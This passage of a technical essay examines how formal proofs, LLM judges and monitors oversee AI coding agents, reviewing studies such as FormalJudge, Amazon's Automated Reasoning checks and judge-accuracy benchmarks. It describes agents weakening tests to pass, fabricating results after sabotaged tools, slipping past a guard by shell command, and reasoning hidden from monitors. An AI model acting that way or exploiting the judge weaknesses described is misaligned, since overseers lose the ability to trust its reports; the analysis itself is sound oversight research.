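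Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier test of 11 compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The test found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in a verified compiler called CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, and its verified optimisation steps had none.

Philipp's work allows a fairer comparison because it covers programs that do the same job. Three established but unverified checkers accepted certificates claiming that sets of conditions had no solution when they did have one. One checker read −010 as −8, because some programming languages use a leading zero to mark base eight. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all of these false certificates. But Philipp found some of the cases by looking for disagreements with the verified checkers, so a mistake shared by both kinds of checker could have gone unnoticed.

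In the same study's attack exercise, the verified checkers withstood the attacks, but Philipp found six gaps in the ordinary code and procedures that policed the agents. One guard stopped an agent from changing a protected specification with its editing tools, but not with a shell command. This is the script hole from the running example, and the proofs about the checkers did not cover it.

The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for proofs than it looks. The attack mostly searched for crashes and memory faults, and Lean's language rules prevent many memory faults even without proofs. The archive parser had no proofs, yet its own code had no memory faults either. So the 105 million runs are better evidence for the benefits of programming in Lean than for the proofs. Donaldson (2026) recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but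 never their absence. The same limit applies to eight months of searching for protocol bugs, although a dedicated search that finds nothing is still valuable evidence.

Because the faults cluster, testers know where to look. The shim layers, specifications and helper tools in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assume to be correct. They built a toolkit that tests only these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so the figure overstates its ability, and it is unknown how many new bugs it would catch. The tests are simple. One gives the verification tools a program that should fail and checks that it does. Another disables pieces of the code to see whether verification still passes, which is how the toolkit finds the hole in IronFleet's specification.

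### Ordinary code and learned judgment

In all of these cases, the unverified part was ordinary code. Symbolic Software could check one line of the signature check against a published standard, and Cryspen could then fix that line for every possible input. If someone finds that the LLM judge passes weakened tests, there is no faulty line to correct. They can reword the judge's instructions or train it further, but either change may alter its verdicts on other cases, so they have to measure its performance again.

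The cases also don't show whether the billing company should spend its next month on proofs or on the judge. The studies count faults, but the catch rate depends on how often each fault causes a failure, which varies enormously. Verdi's memory bug appears only when a server has missed half a million requests, whereas one of the libcrux bugs made real messages unreadable. None of the systems contained a learned judge, so the studies provide no estimate of how a judge's errors compare with those of the code around it.

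They do suggest where to look for trouble in the code that handles the judge's answers. Stage five has only 202 possible inputs, few enough for the company to test them all, as long as the judge always returns a whole number from 0 to 100. A language model might instead return "85/100" or a written refusal. If the code treats anything unreadable as 0, the session passes without an alert, much as IronFleet's build tool passed programs when the prover crashed. Testing all 202 inputs wouldn't reveal this, because none of them is an unreadable answer.

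The company can fix that with a line of code that sends every unreadable answer to a person. But if the judge gives a weakened test a score of 12, the answer is readable, and stage five will correctly raise no alert.

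## What does a proof establish when a language model supplies the facts?

Proofs about the code around an LLM judge cannot correct a wrong score, so several research groups have tried to use proof in the judgment itself. In their systems, a language model translates the case into logical conditions, and an automated solver checks whether they hold.

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind for overseeing AI agents. They argue that a language model supervising another inherits its unreliability, and they want oversight to rest on proof instead of opinion.

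### A trip to Paris in four steps

In the paper's worked example, a user asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and three hotel nights for $300 starting on 15 March. FormalJudge checks the result in four steps.

1. Splitting the request. A language model turns the request into small facts to look up: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.

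2. Extracting the facts. Ordinary code reads whatever is in structured fields, such as prices and dates. A language model answers the remaining questions from the transcript.

3. Writing the formulas. A language model writes the user's rules as formulas in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs.

4. Checking the formulas. Dafny passes them to Z3, a widely used solver.

Only the fourth step comes with a proof, although engineers could also verify the code in step two. For the Paris trip, the solver evaluates two formulas:

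total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true

if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

The verdict of "unsafe" is correct, because the traveller would pay for a night before arriving. But the second formula doesn't match the request. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, so the formula should be check-in = arrival. Instead, it also accepts any later date. If the agent had booked the hotel from 18 March, the traveller would have had no room for the first two nights, and FormalJudge would have passed the booking as safe without any error by the solver. The mistake in the formula is easy to miss because it gives the right answer for the one booking in the example.

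Another example in the paper has a similar gap. An email tells the user that they have won $1,000, and the user asks an agent to claim the prize. One requirement is that the agent warn the user about signs of a scam. The Dafny program flags the agent if it opened a suspicious link, or if it encouraged the user without giving a warning. In every other case, the program returns "safe", with the explanation that the agent properly warned about the scam. An agent that doesn't open the link, encourage the user, or mention the scam therefore passes with a false explanation.

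The proof also covers only one case, not every possible input, because FormalJudge fixes the facts as constants before the solver runs. Once the five facts about the Paris trip are fixed, two lines of Python give the same answer as Dafny and Z3. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless criticise judges that write checking scripts in Python, because a script tests specific runs and may have bugs of its own. Dafny can also prove claims about all inputs. If an engineer asked it to prove that the rules reject every booking with a late check-in, the proof would fail and expose the error, but the programs printed in the paper don't state any property of that kind.

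Zhou and colleagues also describe the system as immune to persuasion because the solver works on facts, not the agent's explanations. This is true of the solver, but the model that extracts the facts reads the agent's final answer and, for some questions, its intermediate steps. In one set of tests, that model also receives at most 1,500 characters of any file, so it could wrongly conclude that a long file lacks a figure that appears further down.

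### What the results measure

FormalJudge is more accurate than ordinary LLM judges. Zhou and colleagues ran transcripts from agents built on seven language models through three benchmarks and measured how often each kind of judge gave the right verdict. The ranges cover the seven models.

| Benchmark | What the judge must detect | Plain LLM judge | Judge that writes Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
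| Agent-SafetyBench | Harmful actions | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench | Broken user requirements | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
| Deceivers | Made-up results | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

The paper reports an average gain of 16.6 percentage points over the plain judge, although the 21 gains in its table average 17.7. Compared with the judge that writes Python, the average gain is about 10 points on Agent-SafetyBench, 5 on VitaBench and 19 on Deceivers.

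The result on Deceivers needs the most care. Agents in this benchmark have to read a file and report on it, and in half of the cases the researchers sabotaged the tools, so that they returned errors or irrelevant text. An agent counts as deceptive if it then gives a substantial answer without admitting the problem. FormalJudge's first formula for deception is:

a tool had an error, and the answer is substantial, and the agent disclosed no problem

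This is almost the definition of the label. The plain judge gets only the transcript and an instruction to decide whether the agent was honest, so part of the gap between the methods may come from giving only one of them the definition.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the prompt for the judge that writes Python also lists tool failures and disclosure among the things to check, and that judge still does 19 points worse. A likely reason is that FormalJudge asks a model fifteen separate yes-or-no questions, each with only the relevant part of the transcript. If so, most of the improvement comes from the narrow questions and little from the solver. Testing a judge that answers similar questions and then reasons about the answers in words would help settle this. The appendix describes such a judge, but the table of main results leaves it out.

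Narrow questions may also explain why a judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate in judging agents ten times its size. A larger agent doesn't make it harder to see that a tool returned an error.

These percentages all depend on how the researchers decided which verdicts were right. According to the main text, three language models each assessed every transcript three times, and the majority verdict became the "ground truth". One of the three, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge in the main comparison. This doesn't obviously favour FormalJudge, since the plain judge used the same model, but an error that the models share would count as correct for either method. The appendix lists other sources for the labels, including a single model for VitaBench and the sabotaged tools for Deceivers. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how these fit with the vote.

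FormalJudge also gave agents feedback. Over three rounds, the safety score of an agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. But the feedback included the Dafny program, so the agent could see the rules while revising its work. An agent that saw the Paris formula could learn that a late check-in passes.

Most of the remaining errors came from the language models, which split requests wrongly or extracted the wrong facts. Zhou and colleagues concede that formal verification alone can't solve this. For the billing company, that is a serious limit. A formula for weakened tests might be:

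violation = the agent edited a test, and the old test was right

Code can extract the first fact from the log if the log is complete. Establishing the second means answering the question that the LLM judge already had to answer.

### How often the translation goes wrong

Amazon sells a product, Automated Reasoning checks, that divides the work in the same way. It compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. Language models translate the policy and each answer into logic, and a solver works out whether the answer follows from the policy.

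An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* where the solver is clearly useful. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar, but then the discount is at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

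A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 with the 40% discount, but the solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 and accepting the smaller discount brings the total to $35.34. Two language models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer and gave plausible reasoning.

The solver can only do this if the translation is right. An and colleagues tested the product on 563 questions and answers about published policies, three times each, without letting anyone correct the translated policies. By default, the product approves an answer only if three separate translations agree and the solver proves that the answer follows. It gave 179 approvals, of which 169 were right and 10 were wrong. That leads to three quite different scores:

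soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

precision = right approvals / all approvals = 169/179 = 94.4%

recall = right approvals / all correct answers = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

An and colleagues emphasise soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that this measure rewards abstaining. A product that never approved anything would score 100%. Someone who has received an approval needs to know the precision instead, which is the share of approvals that are correct. About one approval in 18 was wrong.

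With a single translation, there were 27 wrong approvals and recall was 28.0%. Requiring the translations to agree reduced the wrong approvals to 10. The agreement rule can't catch a misreading that all three models share, or an error in the translated policy itself. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, combines translations by two models with expert review, but still warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

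Ordinary LLM judges did surprisingly well on the same questions. When three of them had to approve an answer unanimously, their precision was 92.4%, only two points below that of Amazon's product, and they approved more than twice as many of the correct answers. They also approved 30 wrong answers, compared with 10 for the product. Some of that difference arises because the judges approved more answers overall, 396 compared with 179. If a wrong approval is a serious problem and a person can handle everything that isn't approved, Amazon's product is the better choice.

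Correcting the translation by hand helped in a smaller test of 62 cases on one airline's refund policy. After people spent several person-hours revising the translated policy, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, although only about a third of the test cases were new to the people making the revisions. Even a perfect translation couldn't fix one problem, because the airline's own text offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway qualifies.

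Amazon doesn't make these distinctions in its marketing. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". In the test by An and colleagues, the product's soundness was above 99%, but it approved only 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

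In a guide for start-ups, AWS writes that the product "never asserts something it cannot prove". In a narrow sense this is true even of the ten wrong approvals, because the solver did prove each of those answers, but from a translation that contained an error. The guide does describe translation as the first of two steps, and AWS tells developers that understanding this split shows them where to put their effort.

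*Prove What You Can* (2026) presents a more careful way to label such results. The method checks each step of a model's reasoning separately and marks the answer as fully, partially or not validated. It leaves out any step it can't translate or prove, instead of counting it against the answer. A fully validated answer still depends on a model having translated every step correctly, but the label shows when the proof has gaps.

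Specifying a piece of software is harder than translating one answer. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 reports of 500 real bugs and asked it to write a formal specification of the repaired code for each. Three language-model auditors then tried to find flaws in each specification, for instance by looking for a faulty program that would satisfy it. Averaged over three verification systems, only 56% of the specifications passed.

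The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the repair required. The parts the model did specify were mostly right, and only 3.9% of the specifications would have accepted a faulty version of the functions they described. The Paris formula has a different fault, because it covers the hotel date but describes it too loosely.

When Ma and colleagues gave a model a correct specification, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 85% to 95%, but the share didn't improve when the model wrote its own. However, they prepared the correct specifications with access to the human-written repair, which nobody has while an agent is still working on the bug.

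The audit is also a judgment by language models, and Ma and colleagues call its verdicts "evidence rather than proof". They say nobody can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. The billing company could still use one of their mechanical checks, which requires the specification to reject the code as it was before the repair. The equivalent for the Paris formula is to test it on a few bad bookings, and a single late check-in would reveal the error.

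### Keeping the judgment outside the proof

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, instead proves things only about the code around a model and labels every judgment an assumption. Koomullil, who works at the company Ascendr, uses Lean to check the proofs. The aim is to verify computations such as "the contradicted claims make up at most 5% of this answer", not conclusions such as "this diagnosis is correct".

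Suppose a medical system recommends a drug. A language model splits the recommendation into claims, and another model scores how strongly each retrieved document supports or contradicts each claim. Verified code adds up the scores and blocks the recommendation if too much of it is contradicted. The proof covers the sum and the threshold, but assumes that the claims together match the recommendation and that the scores are right.

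Koomullil's certificates rest on five assumptions of this kind about models or human judgment:

- The scores for support and contradiction are correct.
- The separate claims together mean the same as the original answer.
- Rewordings labelled as harmless keep the meaning of a text, and edits labelled as significant change it.
- A model's stated confidence in each step of its reasoning is not too high.
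- Repeated samples from a model are independent.

Mathematics can't remove the first four assumptions, because they concern whether a model or a person has understood something correctly. Koomullil wants every user of the system to keep measurements that support each assumption and to repeat them on a schedule. Koomullil considers a deployment without these measurements impossible to audit, even if every proof checks. Keeping them is more transparent than issuing a certificate that only reads "verified", and it fits Li and colleagues' advice to mark assumed links in an oversight claim.

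The assumptions can fail often even when the theorem is sound. One of the certificates concerns search systems that turn a text into a list of numbers and look for documents with similar numbers. The certificate is useful only if changing a question's meaning shifts the numbers more than rewording it does. With one commercial model, this held for about 30% of short questions, but for all 64 longer passages in a second test.

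Koomullil also tested a gate that checks an agent's actions before they run. The agent, built on GPT-5, refused more than 95% of the prompts meant to trick it into doing harm, which left few unsafe actions for the gate to catch. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 directly, such as reading a password file or deleting another user's files.

The gate blocked 12 of the 18 attempts, or 67%, which is below Koomullil's target of 95%. A deny-list, which blocks commands that match forbidden patterns, stopped 5, or 28%. Neither blocked any of the six harmless but destructive actions in the test. Because there were only 18 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the gate is wide, from 44% to 89%.

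All six misses were actions that satisfied the rules, so the proof was not at fault, and blocking more would have required different rules. Five were deletions in a series of six, and the rule allowed five. One can argue that these five shouldn't count as misses. In the other miss, the agent moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files didn't check their age.

For the same reason, we can learn little about the value of proofs from the gate's lead over the deny-list. The same rules in ordinary, bug-free code would have blocked the same twelve actions. The proof adds assurance that the gate has no exceptions for an agent to find. All of the rules concern file paths, ages, owners and numbers of deletions, so, like the hard rules in stage three, they couldn't be used to tell whether an edit weakened the billing test.

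### What the next stage does with a guarantee

A reader who thinks "proved" covers the facts may stop checking them. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, looked for this behaviour in language models. They gave models C or C++ functions with notes from a program-analysis tool, and asked whether each function contained a security vulnerability. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The prompt described the analysis as exact for the given code, but a model could refute the false notes by reading that code.

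One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a replication with seven other models, four lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations. They helped the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions instead of 67%, apparently because it looked for the check that was reported missing and found it.

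The model's written answers fit this explanation. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms, but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. It was able to catch more of the false assurances, since it refuted 76% of them, and 79% of the false alarms, when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately.

The size of the effect varies. One model that flagged almost every function hardly reacted to either kind of note. In a later test on new functions, the DeepSeek model's loss from false assurances was only 6 points and not statistically significant, while a model that had initially seemed unaffected lost 11 points. The notes also weren't formal proofs, and Liu and Gao studied short functions in isolation. The direction of the effect is still worrying for oversight, because a false guarantee hides a violation, which is more serious than a false alarm that mostly wastes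 time.

Warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims still to verify raised detection by 18 points in the first test, but on new functions the gain was only 7 points and not significant. Checking every claim against the code in a separate call to the model, then showing the auditor which claims the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was 6 points and not significant.

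This gives the billing company a reason to be careful with a stage like FormalJudge, though such a stage has advantages. The model answers narrower questions, and when a verdict is wrong, an engineer can see which fact or formula was responsible. The lay summary of *FormalJudge* for the ICML conference describes this kind of judging as more transparent and easier to inspect.

But if the stage reports an edit to the billing test as verified, the reviewer, or a later model, may not check whether the old test was really wrong. It would be safer to list the facts behind the verdict and mark which came from the log and which a model supplied. A second call could then check the model's facts against the transcript, starting with the ones that favour the agent.

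## How accurate are language-model judges when they are measured?

In the running example, the LLM judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, but those numbers were made up. Researchers have measured real judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels. Some judges do little better than guessing, while others agree with the labels about as well as people agree with each other. A judge's accuracy seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model.

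### Judges that approve too much and judges that flag too much

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a National University of Singapore study in which 14 language models from 2025 judged feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. For an oversight judge, that would be a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25%.

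A single accuracy figure hides this weakness. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge with those rates is right in about

0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 25% = 88.9%

of cases. A judge that approved everything without reading it would be right in 90%.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in a study of office assistants that remember earlier tasks. The study used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to judge whether each reply was unsafe, for instance because it leaked private information. A human annotator then labelled 855 of the replies. The judge flagged 175 of the 177 unsafe replies, but also 112 of the 678 safe ones, giving it a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 83.5%. At that specificity, the billing company would get about 16,500 false alarms from its 99,990 acceptable actions each day.

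Al-Tawaha and colleagues also sorted 159 disagreements between the judge and the annotator by cause. In about half, the judge had flagged ordinary office work as a violation. In 31, it cited information that wasn't in the reply. It flagged one reply for revealing a patient's details from memory, although the reply never mentioned that patient. In another 26, it counted sending a person their own data as a leak.

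The same judge raised 58 false alarms on 252 replies in a simulated university office, but only 2 on 186 replies to real emails from the energy company Enron, where it agreed with the annotator 98.9% of the time. That figure may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the Enron set had fewer than 20 real violations and, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge, models have probably seen the Enron emails in training.

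Neither study establishes why one group of judges approved too much and the other judge flagged too much. One plausible reason is that they were asked different questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a long list of violations to look for, some broad enough to fit normal work. The judges in Singapore had to find a mistake in feedback that looked reasonable, which takes effort, and a judge that misses the mistake approves the feedback. If this explanation is right, the billing company should worry more about misses than about false alarms, because a weakened test also looks reasonable until someone works out the correct total.

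Many researchers report Cohen's kappa as well as plain agreement, to correct for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judge and the human agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that approves everything has a κ of 0, and the one that is right in 88.9% of cases has a κ of about 0.25.

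*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a language-model judge agreed with the author's labels for safety risk 72.2% of the time, but giving every item the most common label would have scored 79.6%. The judge matched none of the author's labels on the 11 items labelled as risky. One person wrote both the items and the labels, so the result is weak evidence about judges in general. However, the judge's instructions described the expected behaviour for each item, which should have made its task easier.

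### When the text differs from the validation set

Developers usually validate a safety judge once, on a fixed set of labelled examples, and other people then use it on whatever text they have. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on text from models under attack. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counts as harmful, and compared them with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. All four are small, specialised models from around 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model of late 2026 would do.

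On a set of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). Changing the threshold for flagging a reply didn't help. On replies from one Llama model, JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would again give 50%.

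Accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to undisguised harmful requests ranged from 45% for the Llama model to 58% for a larger Gemma model. A company that measures its judge on one coding agent can't assume the same accuracy after switching to another.

These numbers look worse than they would on ordinary traffic because, to save labelling effort, the researchers labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful. Their definition of harm may also differ from the judges', because a reply counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked.

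A second stage in an oversight pipeline faces the same kind of selection, though. The filter that discards 95% of the flags from Anthropic's main monitor receives none of the easy cases that the monitor has already cleared. A company that measures such a filter's error rate on ordinary transcripts will probably overestimate how well it works.

### Whether a bigger or newer model helps

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares eight judges of moderate size. Four are Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and four are successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The paper also includes GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for reference. It uses four datasets. In LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena, the judge picks the better of two answers. LLMBar uses pairs designed to mislead, while the other two cover broad everyday requests. In Judge's Verdict,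 the judge grades technical answers on a three-level scale.

| Dataset | Cases | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Making the model almost 20 times larger helped a lot on the misleading pairs and a little on Chatbot Arena. The larger model scored slightly lower on the other two datasets, but the differences are within the margin of error. Most of the gain came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. None of the differences between consecutive MiniMax releases was statistically significant.

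Better judges were also less biased, but not free of bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of the LLMBar pairs. The best MiniMax release did so on 11.7%, and the newest on 14.7%. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.547 on a measure of how easily harmless padding swayed the judge, while the MiniMax models scored about 0.13.

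The leading models of mid-2026 did poorly on a much harder task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's choice of the better proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%.

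Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models' scores aren't distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better when it thought for longer, since it scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Baig and colleagues found one clear cause of the errors. Each proposal responds to a question, such as why defences that pass a benchmark fail in practice. The researchers and the models were given the same rubric, under which they were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answers its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 picked the researchers' favourite in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals respond to different questions. If the overall 60% comes from the same runs, it did so in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answer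 the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

That error could easily occur in an oversight pipeline. The user asked the coding agent to make the failing billing test pass, and the agent did so by weakening the test. A judge that gives too much weight to fulfilling the request would approve the change.

In other respects the comparison with *TASTE* is too pessimistic. An expert can work out the correct billing total, but nobody can look up which research proposal is better. The researchers also discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models couldn't do. One reader of the forum post on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

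### What a panel of judges adds

Because similar judges share many of their errors, a panel adds less than its size suggests, and Yang and colleagues measured how much less. They sampled several votes from the same judge and took the majority. In their model, each case has its own chance q that a vote on it will be correct, which they draw from a beta distribution. Its two parameters depend on the judge's accuracy p and the correlation ρ between the errors of two votes:

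α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

The votes are nearly independent when ρ is near 0, because all cases are then about equally hard. When ρ is near 1, the judge gets almost every case either always right or always wrong, so more votes add almost nothing. With p = 0.80 and ρ = 0.7, the majority of three votes is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if the votes were independent.

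The measured correlations on LLMBar were about that high or higher, at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The formula's predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

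Debates between two judges changed the results more. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 89.7% on LLMBar after debating with GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 scores 90.0% alone, so a company would do just as well by using it without the debate. The debate code also counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues don't credit the gains to the debate.

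In the Singapore study, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing, which made majority voting less reliable. AICET got better results by rejecting feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it. In estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid, the largest error was 2.8% under this rule, compared with 14.8% under majority voting. The rule suits judges that approve too much, but it would probably make the results worse with judges like the one that raised 112 false alarms.

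The choice of judges can change a study's conclusion. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a method for making language models safer and scores it with three open-weight judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All three gave the same label on only 22.4% of 275,966 items. The paper uses the majority label, but for some of the models tested, scoring the same replies with a single judge turns an apparent safety improvement into a decline, or the reverse.

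Agreement between judges does not show that they are accurate. In *Before You Continue* (2026), two automated judges agreed on 96.6% of 986 replies, with a κ of 0.93. When a human annotator checked labels from another part of the same project, κ was only 0.53. The two figures cover different replies, so they aren't directly comparable, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges working on the same dataset were almost unanimous and consistently wrong about several kinds of harmful request.

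All of these judges also read the same text, so none of them can catch what the text leaves out. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic is increasingly concerned about this, because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

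Anthropic has responded by also monitoring the model's internal activity. The company now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate this activity into text. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be valuable as a second layer.

### How good the human labels are

Every accuracy figure here depends on people having labelled the cases correctly. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the judge is right with probability a, the labels are right with probability h, and their errors are independent. Then they agree with probability

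a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If the judge and the labellers are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the labels only 82% of the time, so the test understates the judge's accuracy. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the test can overstate it.

Experts often disagree on open questions. Before any discussion, the researchers who scored the proposals for *TASTE* agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, little more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion. It reached 77% in the final benchmark, which also requires a gap of at least two points. Some of the original disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and others were differences of opinion about whether a technique would work.

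This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, but a company that drops every transcript on which its experts disagree will measure its judge only on clear cases, while the alerts that matter may include many unclear ones. The 77% is also uncertain. When Baig and colleagues counted only the pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified.

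On some tasks, language-model judges already agree with human labels as much as humans agree with each other. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge reached a κ of 0.62 with the human labels, while the human annotators reached 0.56 with each other. Those labels are noisy, so a better judge could hardly have scored much higher. On PandaLM, where people agree much more, the best judge reached 0.75 and the humans 0.92. Human agreement is easier to match when the experts often disagree, so matching it is a poor reason to trust a judge.

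### What predicts a reliable judge

Language-model judges do best on narrow questions on which experts agree. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how well AI systems for robots and similar machines recognise danger, gives its judges specific points to check, such as whether a response identifies the source of the risk and the right next action. Two experts scored 400 responses and settled their disagreements. GPT-5 agreed with them more closely than any other judge did, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. In the part of the benchmark that covers sequences of events, GPT-5's false-positive rate was 5.9%, which corresponds to wrongly passing 3 of the 51 responses the experts had failed.

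*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports how accurately two judges, one of them GPT-5.4-mini, labelled AI models' reactions when a user disagrees with them. Each judge matched about 82% of 320 human labels. The judges answered different questions about the same texts, and both did worst when labelling what happened to the disputed claim, the question on which the two human annotators also agreed least.

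A model's general ability is a weaker guide to how well it judges. In the Singapore study, a high rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard didn't predict how much invalid feedback a model would catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-ranked, caught 53.5% of it, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agent tasks when *TASTE* appeared, but both scored near chance on it. Very small models judge badly, so some ability is necessary.

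A judge's stability when the answers swap places is a more useful sign of its accuracy. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues compared on LLMBar, the share of verdicts that changed after the swap had a correlation of −0.957 with accuracy. On *TASTE*, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals swapped places, and Baig and colleagues found that the models that changed more tended to score lower. Eight judges on one dataset are too few to establish a rule, but this test has the advantage of needing no human labels.

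The billing company's judge reads one session at a time, so engineers can't test it by swapping two answers. They could instead reword a harmless comment in the transcript or reorder the judge's guidelines, and see whether the score crosses 70. If it does, they shouldn't rely on that verdict. A score that stays the same can still be wrong, as it would be if the judge gave the weakened test a 12 every time.

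## How do safety cases treat the judgment they depend on?

Suppose the billing company has to convince a regulator that its coding agent is safe to use. It could present its proofs, tests and measurements as a safety case, in which the judge's accuracy would be one of several claims.

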